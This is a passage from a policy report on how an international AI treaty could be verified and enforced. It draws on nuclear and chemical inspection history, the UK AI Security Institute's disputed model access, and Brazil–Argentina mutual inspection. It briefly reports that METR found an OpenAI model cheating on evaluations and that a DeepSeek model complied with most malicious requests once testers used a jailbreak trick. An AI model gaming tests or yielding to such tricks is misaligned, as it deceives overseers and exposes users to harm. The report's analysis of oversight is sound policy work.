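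As of November, the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. Iran blames the attacks for the standoff and says it can't grant safe access to the damaged sites. Western governments reply that the IAEA's Director General sees no technical obstacle. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA counts as significant. Inspectors haven't been able to check this stockpile since the attacks.

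The votes show how much depends on the voting rule.

| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Further resolution, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

All three passed easily, but they would have failed if the Board had needed two-thirds of its 35 members, or 24 votes. The OPCW's Executive Council generally needs a two-thirds majority. A simple majority is probably better for an AI treaty, because many governments would rather abstain than offend the United States or China.

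Iran also faced a penalty that Russia and China couldn't veto. Under the 2015 deal, a participant could trigger a procedure known as "snapback", which restored the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Western governments used snapback in 2025, which restored six earlier resolutions, though Iran disputes its legality. Snapback hasn't got inspectors into the bombed sites.

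### Whether these failures count against an "IAEA for AI"

Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, argues in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that anyone who wants to copy the IAEA should study the record of enforcement in Iran and in the chemical weapons cases in Syria and Ukraine. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can punish a state on its own authority, so enforcement depends on what the great powers want. The Iran deal lost much of its force when the United States changed its position, and Russia shielded Syria. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

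The objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because an AI treaty would have to restrain the great powers themselves. The IAEA has mostly dealt with smaller states, which a great power could choose to pressure.

Wasil still grants that both organisations gave governments valuable information, and argues that an agreement needn't last forever if it holds long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Miles Brundage, another AI policy researcher, similarly favours such a body in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, and thinks it may be necessary, but not sufficient. He points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it.

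North Korea, which Wasil doesn't discuss, is good evidence for both sides. Inspectors caught a false declaration within about two months of arriving, fourteen years before the first test explosion. Other governments used some of that time to negotiate a freeze on plutonium production, which held for several years, but they didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, employed more than 50,000 people and had been running for sixteen years when the first defector exposed it in 1989. There were no inspections, so other governments had no finding to enforce.

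Detection is useful if it leaves time to respond. In North Korea's case, 51 days passed between the request for a special inspection and the finding of non-compliance. At the speeds assumed earlier, a million chips would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Brundage adds that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though he says nobody knows yet. Under an AI treaty that copied the IAEA's procedure, a correct finding could come weeks after the model had gone into use.

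### Why most alarms would be false

The obvious remedy is to accuse sooner, but this runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 large computing jobs, and 2% of them break the treaty. Their method catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted jobs. Of the 20 violations it catches 18. Of the 980 permitted jobs it flags 49. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

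18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

A treaty body that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four, even with a detection method that sounds very accurate, because legitimate jobs are so much more common than violations. Catching every violation would raise the share of correct accusations only to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

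A second check helps even more. If inspectors put the 67 flagged jobs through another test with the same error rates, about 16 of the 18 violations would fail again, but only two or three of the 49 honest jobs would. An accusation would then be right about 87% of the time. However, the two checks together would catch 81% of violations instead of 90%.

Treaties put clarification before accusation because suspicions can be wrong. North Korea's safeguards agreement required the country and the IAEA to consult before any special inspection, and one of the two sites that inspectors asked to see in September 1992 was not part of any violation. If the IAEA had made its suspicions about both sites public, it would have been wrong about one.

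The 87% figure holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. Reading the same power sensor twice would only repeat the error, so inspectors who became suspicious because of the power use should re-run a sample of the declared work or compare the site's logs with its customers' records. The state's own explanation is useful mainly because it gives inspectors something new to check.

The result also depends on the guess that 2% of jobs are violations. If the figure were 20%, as it might be for a state with a history of cheating, a single alarm would be right 82% of the time. Inspectors would be justified in considering that history, but the accused state would call it bias. The treaty should therefore require the same steps for every state, whatever the inspectors privately expect.

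Clarification also gives a cheating state time to finish a forbidden run. The IAEA and North Korea exchanged questions and answers for about seven months before the IAEA requested a special inspection. A forbidden run on 100,000 chips would take 289 days, so a similar delay would cover most of it. The example treaty should allow one week for clarification and require the state to preserve all logs and keep all instruments running in the meantime.

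### Publish, retest or pause

A violation could be over quickly, so the treaty body's staff might need powers they can use before the member states meet and vote. Three such powers are worth considering.

The mildest response is to publish the findings. The reports behind the June 2025 finding on Iran became public because the IAEA's Board decided to release them. If an AI testing body needed similar permission, the accused state's allies could block publication. A published finding lets other governments, customers and insurers act without a vote. But a wrong finding could ruin a company, and a detailed one could teach attackers what a model can do. Governments may also regard the results as state secrets. American officials have already told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments, so they are unlikely to welcome foreign ones. A reasonable compromise would be to give the state a week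 to comment, then publish the conclusion and how sure the staff are of it, but keep the methods secret.

The power to demand a retest is justified because a single test can misjudge a model by chance. A retest delays a developer by a few weeks at most, and it can clear a model as well as confirm a violation. States that had agreed to one test before release would find it hard to argue that a second violated their sovereignty, but they could fairly object to a body that kept testing until it got the result it wanted. Under the ban on models that complete an attack in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% is within the limit, but it would fail one test 37% of the time and at least one of two tests 60% of the time. The treaty should therefore allow one retest, at a different institute, and require that the model be judged on all the attempts together. Retesting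 does not address a training run that is still under way.

That would require the body to order a pause, and some published designs would give institutes this power. The case for it is that institutes could act quickly, which matters because a developer can restart a paused run from its last saved checkpoint, but nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. The direct cost is also smaller than it sounds. If an hour on one chip costs $2, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $67 million, and the operator could reduce that by using the chips for other work.

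The sovereignty objection is strongest here, because foreign officials would be stopping a national project, perhaps a military one. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to respect states' sovereign rights, subject to what they have agreed to. A state could lawfully agree to pauses in advance, just as it agrees to inspections, so the obstacle is political. In June 2026 an American executive order set up voluntary testing of new models and, according to the Hoover Institution, explicitly ruled out interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. Until something alarms its leaders, a government that won't give its own officials that power is unlikely to give it to an international body.

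If states did agree to pauses, the rules should account for false alarms. Pausing a run at the first alarm would affect an innocent operator 73% of the time, compared with about 13% after a second, independent check. The staff could have a week for that check before ordering a pause of up to 14 days. The treaty's council could extend the pause by a simple majority but would need a three-quarters vote to lift it early, so, as with snapback, a divided council couldn't stop the pause by failing to agree. Similarly, under the chemical weapons treaty, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection and needs three-quarters of its members to do it.

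No inspector could physically stop a run in a Chinese or American military data centre. But if a state ignored the order to stop, the instruments would show that the chips were still running, and the council could find non-compliance on that fact alone, as the IAEA's Board did when North Korea refused inspectors access. The treaty would have to set the consequence in advance rather than leave it to the Security Council. For example, the other parties might stop selling the state chips, or be released from the training limit themselves. Releasing them from the limit would threaten a state that fears its rivals' progress, but doing so would probably end the treaty.

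## Whether evaluators with national security duties can be neutral

A state accused of breaking an AI treaty will ask who gathered the evidence. If the inspectors work for a rival's security service, the state can dismiss the finding as invented and the inspection as spying, and some other governments will believe it. To do treaty work, an AI safety institute would therefore have to meet three conditions:

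1. It doesn't favour its own country's companies or treat a rival's more harshly.
2. It doesn't use its access to collect intelligence for its government.
3. No single government can stop its work.

Nobody designed the institutes with these conditions in mind, and the best-known ones fall short on at least one of them.

### Whom the institutes serve

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In a letter to MPs, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister responsible announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and said the institute's scientists work closely with the government's defence laboratory. The institute also consults the National Cyber Security Centre when it builds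 its harder hacking tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications.

Britain does fairly well on the first condition. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and the institute has published unwelcome findings about models from several companies. The security links are more of a problem for the second condition. Someone who tests an unreleased model that is good at hacking may learn about flaws in common software before anyone else. One part of GCHQ would want to fix those flaws, and another might want to use them. There is no public evidence that the institute has passed on anything for use in attacks, but the Chinese government has no way to check.

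CAISI, the American institute, openly takes the American side. NIST wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That September, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

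Those figures may well be right. DeepSeek's parameters are public, so others can repeat the test. But the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. After that, CAISI would struggle to persuade Beijing that it could judge a Chinese model fairly in a treaty case. Its ties to US intelligence agencies may also be getting closer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that CAISI and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor standards for new models.

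France placed its institute, INESIA, under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security. The secretariat works for the prime minister and runs INESIA jointly with a department of the economy ministry. INESIA is a grouping of existing bodies with no separate legal existence, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a computer science institute. Because France also has a leading developer, Mistral, France could face suspicion under the first condition as well as the second.

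Some members of the Network are further from the security services. Singapore's institute is at a university, and South Korea's is part of a public electronics research institute. But they too depend on government money, and none of the institutes clearly meets the third condition. A British minister changed his institute's mission, and American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Events in September 2026 also showed that one government could interrupt the work of another's institute.

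### How the British institute lost access to new models

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

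The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. The government first allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, then dropped the restrictions on both models, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. By late July the British institute was testing Mythos 5, the model behind most of the attacks in its containment accident.

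On 1 September Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to selected American organisations only. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for this. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

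On 22 September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump in New York. Business Standard reported that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" between countries on AI, with the UK AI Security Institute in a leading role. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

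A senior American official quoted by Mint said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The request wasn't a punishment for anything the British had done.

The institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release, but it isn't clear how much else it missed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated this as a second refusal by Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

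The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. According to ANI, he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

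The announcement didn't list every model under test. Narayan named one, Gemini 4 Argon, but it comes from Google, which wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request. Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

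### Working with another state's permission

When Bloomberg, NDTV Profit's source, asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House had interrupted the testing with a request, without a law or formal order, and at least one company appears to have complied.

The government kept its framework for reviewing new models confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell what rule, if any, the request was based on. On 9 September, an alliance of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

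Reactions collected by The Next Web differed on how serious this was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led group of institutes that wants early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Brundage called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more capacity than CAISI. The Next Web also suggested that withholding one model may be a single decision and not a policy. The return of access in October supports this milder reading for now, but McBride's explanation still fits what the American official said.

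The White House's reason also shows why early access is valuable. Whoever gets a powerful hacking model first can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, or to attack someone else's. British government pilots have already used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses. If a treaty body's testers shared such discoveries with one government, they would give it a military advantage. The treaty should require testers to report every new flaw to the software's maker before telling any government.

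A treaty would improve on Britain's position by making access an obligation. The example treaty gives designated institutes at least 30 days to test a model before its release, but a 40-day hold would use up all 30. The 30 days should therefore start only when the institutes can run the model.

An order like the one in June would be worse for an international inspectorate than for the British institute. The June order excluded people by nationality, so in a team of five inspectors from five countries, at least four would have lost access. The example treaty needs a tenth clause that bars parties from using export controls or secrecy laws to keep an accepted inspector away from a model or site the treaty covers. If a party did so, the treaty's council could treat it as a refusal of access.

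National laws can't replace such a clause. Britain could require companies to submit any model they sell there, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still had no access to 5.1.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the clearest warning about inspectors with two employers. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The UN had few weapons specialists of its own, so governments lent the commission most of its staff and usually kept paying them.

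The inspectors were effective. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and learned, partly from information governments gave them, that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995, after months of questions about these imports, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the commission to listen to Iraqi communications. In March, The Washington Post reported that for three years American agents had worked among the commission's technicians and hidden eavesdropping equipment in a radio system. The system was officially there to carry pictures from cameras that inspectors had left at Iraqi sites. According to the newspaper, the agents were spying on Iraq's military, and the commission's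 leaders didn't know.

The commission had itself eavesdropped on the Iraqis to find out how they were hiding weapons from it. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of its inspections, said that it later lost control of this work to the United States. Eavesdropping for the inspections was different in principle from eavesdropping for a single government, but the Iraqis had no reason to care about the difference.

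The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let the commission back. The spying wasn't the only cause of the breakdown, because Iraq had obstructed inspections since 1991. But Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies, and it could now cite American newspaper reports as support.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and changed the staffing rules. The new inspectors were employed and paid by the UN, recruited from many countries, and trained in Iraqi culture. A fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue funded the body. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give him intelligence but would get nothing in return.

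Iraq admitted the new inspectors almost three years later, under threat of war. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and an American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles. The new rules had produced inspectors whose conclusions held up, but the rules couldn't stop a great power from acting before the inspectors finished their work.

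An AI treaty body might easily repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Most of the people who can test a frontier model work for companies or national institutes, so a new body that had to start quickly would borrow them. It would also rely on instruments that stay in data centres between visits, and spies in Iraq used such instruments as cover.

### Six safeguards

The treaty could start by making inspectors international civil servants, as UNMOVIC did. A tester from the British institute would resign or take unpaid leave, and the treaty body would pay their salary and decide on promotions. Pay would be a problem, since even the British institute can't match what AI companies pay. Short contracts would also be a problem. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which brings in fresh knowledge, but an inspector who will soon need a job at home has a reason not to annoy their government.

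International status doesn't protect an organisation's head either. In April 2002 the United States persuaded other OPCW members to dismiss the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't get his job back. The example treaty should require a three-quarters majority of all members and a stated reason to remove the director.

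Staff oaths are easy to introduce and somewhat useful. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. UN staff make a similar promise, yet during the Cold War the Soviet Union treated its citizens at the UN as its own employees and made many hand over part of their salaries. An oath mainly gives the organisation grounds to dismiss someone it has caught breaking it. For AI, the oath should also require inspectors to sell any shares in AI companies and accept a waiting period before they work for a company they have inspected.

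Mixed teams make it harder to invent a finding. In January 1998 Iraq turned away a team led by Ritter, complaining that Americans and Britons dominated it. If two inspectors from rival countries must both sign each measurement, neither can fake it alone. But mixed teams make leaks more likely. Suppose that each inspector has a 5% chance of secretly reporting to a government. In a team of five, the chance that at least one does so is

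1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

So a mixed team helps a state that fears false accusations, but a state that fears for its secrets needs some other protection.

Limiting what each evaluator knows can provide some neutrality. The inspectors who read a power sensor don't need to know whose model is running, and the analysts who judge the readings don't need to know where the building is. Only the conclusion has to reach the council. The instruments should store their readings on site, without any radio link, in a form that neither the state nor the inspectors can change or remove without the other.

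The state should also be able to check the instruments for hidden equipment. Inspectors could bring twice as many as they need and let the state choose which half to take apart. If inspectors bring 20 sensors, two of which contain a listening device, and the state opens ten, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (10 × 9) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 76%.

A spy agency would have to accept that risk each time, and being caught once could end the treaty.

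Under assessed funding, every member owes a fixed share of the budget, as members do at the IAEA. A host government then can't close the body by cancelling a grant, as it could with any national institute today. States still pay late or not at all, so the body would need savings. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China 20%. If an AI treaty body used the same scale and kept a year's budget in reserve, it could run for about four and a half years without American payments, or a little over two years if both countries stopped paying.

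States will also insist on the right to reject an inspector. This right reassures a government that suspects a particular person, but it can wreck an inspectorate. Iraq expelled the American inspectors in 1997, and UNSCOM pulled out nearly all of its staff in protest. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. The example treaty's minimum of 20 accepted inspectors isn't quite enough, because a state could accept 20 beginners. The minimum should apply separately to each speciality, such as chip hardware, power monitoring and model testing.

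These rules would cover the treaty body's own staff, but the designated institutes would still belong to national governments and would often recognise whose model they were testing. The treaty body should therefore choose the institutes for each case itself and keep the full test records.

### The case for security-cleared testers

Some of the best testers are good at the job because they are close to security agencies. A tester has to know how to make a pathogen to judge whether a model's instructions for making it would work, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The British institute's hardest hacking tests benefit from a cyber agency that sees real attacks. Developers may also be more willing to give a model without its safeguards to people with security clearance than to an international office with staff from fifty countries.

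The IAEA has faced the same problem. After 1991, its inspectors in Iraq found documents on bomb design. The agency brought in weapons specialists from nuclear-armed states to interpret them, because teaching bomb design to its ordinary staff would have spread knowledge it is meant to contain.

Evaluators don't always need security clearance to get access to a model. METR has no intelligence role, and it still got access to OpenAI's model and found that the model cheated. Clearance doesn't guarantee access either. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and has a well-funded institute with close intelligence links, but the White House still asked American companies to delay the institute's access.

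Enforcing the two rules in the example treaty takes different kinds of staff. Enforcing the limit on training runs means counting chips, reading power sensors and checking logs, none of which requires knowledge of pathogens. International civil servants could do nearly all of this work, which is also the work that brings inspectors closest to a state's secrets. Enforcing the release rule takes cleared specialists, at least for the biological and hacking tests. The specialists could write the tasks and mark the answers while the treaty body's staff choose which version of the model to test, watch the test and keep the records.

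For the most sensitive tasks, the treaty body could ask an American and a Chinese institute to mark the same answers separately. Each would have a reason to favor its own country's model and mark the other's harshly, so agreement between them would be much better evidence than agreement between allies such as Britain and Canada. If they disagreed, a third institute would have to decide, preferably one in a country with no model of its own to protect.

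### Verifiers from states without frontier laboratories

*AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, proposes drawing verifiers from countries without frontier laboratories. It argues that a verifier with such laboratories at home might go easy on them, or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. Australia's developers are far behind, so the country has no leading laboratory to favour and no advanced programme that stolen secrets would help.

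Australia also has experience with arms control treaties. In 1996, when a single state blocked the text of the nuclear test ban in negotiations that required consensus, Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 facilities of the treaty's monitoring system, the third most of any country. Its safeguards office handles its nuclear and chemical obligations, and its new AI Safety Institute is in touch with the leading laboratories. The Lowy Institute notes that nothing connects the safeguards office with the AI Safety Institute, and wants the government to fund a verification research programme that both would help design. Australia has 160 working data centres, with 90 more in development, where researchers could test power monitoring and other methods.

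The proposal deals well with the first condition, favouring one's own companies, but only partly with the second, spying, because a verifier can spy for an ally as well as for itself. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and has its own information-sharing agreement with Britain. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. It claims only that Australia would be a credible contributor to a multilateral body, which is reasonable.

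The third condition is harder for Australia than for Britain. Australia's institute is an advisory body with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. A memorandum with Anthropic provides for joint evaluations, but the June order cut off Australians along with all other foreigners. A country without frontier models has no rivals whose secrets it could gain, but it can only test frontier models developed elsewhere.

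This objection applies much less to the research programme. Researchers could test sensors and chip-counting methods without access to anyone's secret model, using open-weight models for the large training jobs. If Australia let Chinese and American engineers watch the trials and try to fool the sensors, both governments could judge the equipment without trusting Australia. That would be more useful than a promise of neutral inspectors, and it could begin before anyone signs a treaty.

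For the inspections themselves, China would probably want verifiers from countries politically closer to it. The Korean armistice of 1953 let each side pick two countries for a supervisory commission of neutral nations. The UN Command picked Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China picked Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four often split two against two over what they had seen, and in 1956 the UN Command ended their inspections in the South. A fifth member that both sides accepted might have broken the ties. If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on such a country for AI, each might prefer to send its own inspectors.

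## Mutual inspection between rivals: Brazil, Argentina and the AI powers

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992 through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), a small organisation in Rio de Janeiro. The IAEA also checks both countries. If the United States and China can't agree on a neutral inspector for their data centres, they could try a similar arrangement.

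### How the two countries inspect each other

The two governments signed their agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. They promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, they also ruled out any form of possession of nuclear weapons. Both had claimed a right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which need the same device as a bomb, and they gave these up too. Both countries ratified the agreement that December, and ABACC began work in April 1992, according to *ABACC and the Safeguards Regional System* (Marzo, 2019).

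ABACC runs a common accounting system with the same rules in Brazil and Argentina. *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, by Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, describes the system as "full scope", meaning that it covers all nuclear material in both countries. Each country's nuclear authority keeps its own accounts and reports to ABACC, which compares the reports with what its inspectors find.

A commission of four, two from each country, supervises ABACC's work. Below it is a shared secretariat, whose secretary and deputy come from different countries and swap posts every year. The inspectors keep their government jobs and answer to ABACC only during missions. In a global inspectorate that would be a serious conflict of interest, as it was in Iraq. No one at ABACC claims that the inspectors are neutral. Each country knows that the inspectors visiting its plants work for the other government,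 and that its own inspectors will soon visit the other's plants.

The pace of inspections has hardly changed in decades. ABACC (2022) reported 107 inspections and 62 visits to check facility designs in 2021. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections and 61 design visits for 2024. ABACC coordinates short-notice and unannounced inspections with the IAEA. It also trains inspectors regularly, and 81 took part in its courses and workshops in 2023 (*Annual Report 2023*, 2024).

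In December 1991, Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that gives the IAEA the right to inspect all nuclear material in both countries. It took effect in March 1994. The two agencies often inspect together and share some cameras and seals, but each has to reach its own conclusions. The two countries therefore could not agree to overlook a violation unless they also fooled the IAEA. The IAEA's Board can find either country in non-compliance, which ABACC's commission would struggle to do, since neither side can outvote the other. The 1991 agreement lets a country suspend or end the arrangement if it discovers a serious breach.

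### Eleven years of preparation

In the 1970s military governments ruled both countries and competed for influence in South America. Both refused to join the non-proliferation treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and both started secret work on enriching uranium. They moved from there to mutual inspection in small steps:

- In May 1980, after settling a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river, they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.
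- In November 1983 Argentina revealed its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, having told Brazil's president first.
- In November 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, set up a joint working group on nuclear policy.
- In July 1987 Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu. Brazil announced its own enrichment work that September, again after telling its neighbour, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988.
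- In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug, apparently for a nuclear test.
- In November 1990 the two countries adopted the common accounting system. They agreed to exchange lists of their facilities and nuclear material, and to look at each other's central records.

The presidents of Brazil and Argentina had seen the most sensitive plants at least four years before any inspector had a right to enter them. Officials compared lists and accounts before they measured any material. Each step revealed a little more, and the country taking it lost little if the other failed to do the same.

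Domestic politics helped too. The civilian presidents wanted control over nuclear programmes that their armed forces had run in secret, and foreign inspectors made it harder for a general to restart one.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

Arguments over secrets continued after twelve years of mutual inspection. In the early 2000s Brazil was preparing a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, with centrifuges its navy had developed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter uranium-235. Brazil put panels around the machines and said the panels protected an original design from industrial spies. Some foreign experts suspected that the design drew more on European technology than Brazil admitted.

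In early 2004 the IAEA objected that its inspectors couldn't see enough. Brazil replied that inspectors had accepted covered centrifuges at a smaller navy plant. At the time, the IAEA was also trying to get full access in Iran, which would have noticed any special treatment for Brazil.

They settled in November 2004. The panels stayed, but Brazil agreed to let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around the machines. Inspectors can work with that view because the uranium that goes into an enrichment plant has to come out again. Suppose that a plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, and turns it into fuel enriched to 4% and waste with 0.3%. The amount of fuel must be

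10,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 1,111 kg,

and the remaining 8,889 kg is waste. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment at both ends without seeing a centrifuge. They would miss uranium that the operator fed in and drew off through a hidden pipe, which is why they needed to see the pipework. Their swabs could also reveal enrichment far above 4%.

This managed access worked because Brazil wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges, while the inspectors needed to track the uranium. Covering the racks could similarly protect the design of AI chips. But AI inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing, which would bring them closer to learning how the developer trains its models, the thing it most wants to hide.

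Before the Resende plant opened in 2006, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on what inspectors could see. An AI treaty should likewise settle this before an operator switches on the chips.

### What the United States and China could copy

ABACC's arrangements would be easy to copy. A joint secretariat could have an American head and a Chinese deputy who swap roles every year. Each country could contribute the same number of inspectors and receive the same number of visits. The inspectors could come from CAISI and a Chinese institute, with chip and power engineers added to both teams.

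ABACC's pace would be too slow, though. Suppose that each country declared 40 large data centres and the joint body carried out 112 inspections a year, 56 in each country. Inspectors would reach each site about once every 261 days, so they would probably visit during a 289-day run on 100,000 chips. But a million chips could finish the same run in 29 days, which would cut the chance of a visit to about 11%. As with the global inspectorate, permanently installed instruments would have to do most of the monitoring.

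The politics would be much harder to reproduce. By 1991 Argentina and Brazil were giving up their secret programmes, and neither had a bomb. The United States and China are still racing each other. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

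Brazil and Argentina were also roughly equal in nuclear technology, so each stood to learn about as much as it revealed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the United States has more to lose from each inspection. China might suspect that a limit on training runs was meant to preserve an American lead. Giving each side the same number of inspections wouldn't remove either worry.

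Accounting would be harder as well, because inspectors can weigh uranium but can only infer what a chip has been doing.

A fierce arms race doesn't rule out mutual inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. For the next thirteen years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it, while their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could check what leaves a chip factory in much the same way. But both governments had already decided that they could do without those missiles. The United States and China haven't made that decision about larger AI models, and they would have to make it themselves, however the inspectorate was designed.

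### A joint paper on verification

Scholars from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. The paper looks at lessons from past cooperation and at how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" could become "this data centre carried out no training run above 10^27 FLOP in March".

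They then discuss three approaches, which they see as complementary:

1. Oversight-based verification presumably relies on people who audit records, interview staff and visit sites, as ABACC's inspectors do.
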